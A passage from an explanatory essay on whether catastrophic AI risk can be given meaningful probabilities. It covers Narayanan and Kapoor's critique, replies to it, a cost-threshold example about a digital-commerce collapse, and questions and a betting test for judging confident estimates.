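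Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but AI has never wiped out a species like ours. A forecaster can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

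A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1%. With common scoring rules, it would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to show which was better. So a forecaster could exaggerate every one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold and still look excellent. They add that a democratic government has to explain its reasons to the people whose freedom it limits, which it can't do if the forecaster has only guessed.

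One reader replied that uncertainty applies to low estimates of the risk as well as high ones. To call the risk "negligible" is also to estimate it, though more vaguely. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies differently, arguing that when a choice can't wait, rough and disputed probabilities are all anyone has. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large set of past launches to count either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

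Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger against treating 3% as a measurement than against using numbers to find out whether a disagreement matters. Suppose a collapse would cost $11.5 trillion, as in the earlier worked example, and a plan for paper orders and emergency cash would cut that by a tenth. If the plan costs $5 billion, it is worth buying when the probability of a collapse is above about 0.4%. The two people in the first table put the chance of a month-long collapse at 0.6% and 9.6%, so both should support it. If the plan costs $50 billion, the threshold is about 4%, so their disagreement matters because only the person with the higher estimate should support the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, since they favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risks.

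A collapse of digital commerce is also easier to study than extinction. Outages provide evidence about how many systems can fail at once and how long repairs take, so a forecaster can support some steps with data. But the forecaster still has to rely mostly on judgement when extrapolating from failures that last days in a few places to one that lasts months in many.

### Questions to ask

A reader who meets a confident estimate can ask its author:

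- What exactly would count? The answer should give the countries, the systems, the number of days and the number of deaths.
- By when? A 2% yearly chance is 18% over ten years and 87% over a century.
- Which steps does the estimate include, and which of them have evidence behind them? Yardeni had evidence for one.
- Does it allow for other routes, and for one step making the next more likely?
- How likely is the argument to be wrong, and what would the risk be then?
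- How often should smaller failures happen if the estimate is right, and how often do they?
- Who gets the blame if it is wrong? Quiggin points out that managers who skipped Y2K repairs risked lawsuits, while those who overspent could credit their own repairs when nothing happened.

A reader can also ask what evidence would change the author's mind, and by how much. Someone who expects a collapse within ten years should lower the estimate if open-weight models as good as today's best closed ones circulate for three years without any large country losing its payment systems for even a week. A sceptic should raise theirs if attackers bring down the same national payment system several times while engineers are rebuilding it. An author who can't name any such evidence is probably not basing the estimate on evidence.

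A final test is whether the author will bet on the estimate. Winnings would be hard to collect after a collapse, so the sceptic can pay first. Suppose the sceptic gives the author $100 today, and the author repays $300 in ten years if there has been no collapse. An author who is 90% sure of a collapse expects to repay only $30 on average, so should be glad to accept, even after allowing for interest. Plenty of honest people dislike gambling or don't trust a stranger to pay in 2036, so a refusal doesn't prove much. But someone who refuses these terms without such a reason probably doesn't believe the 90%.
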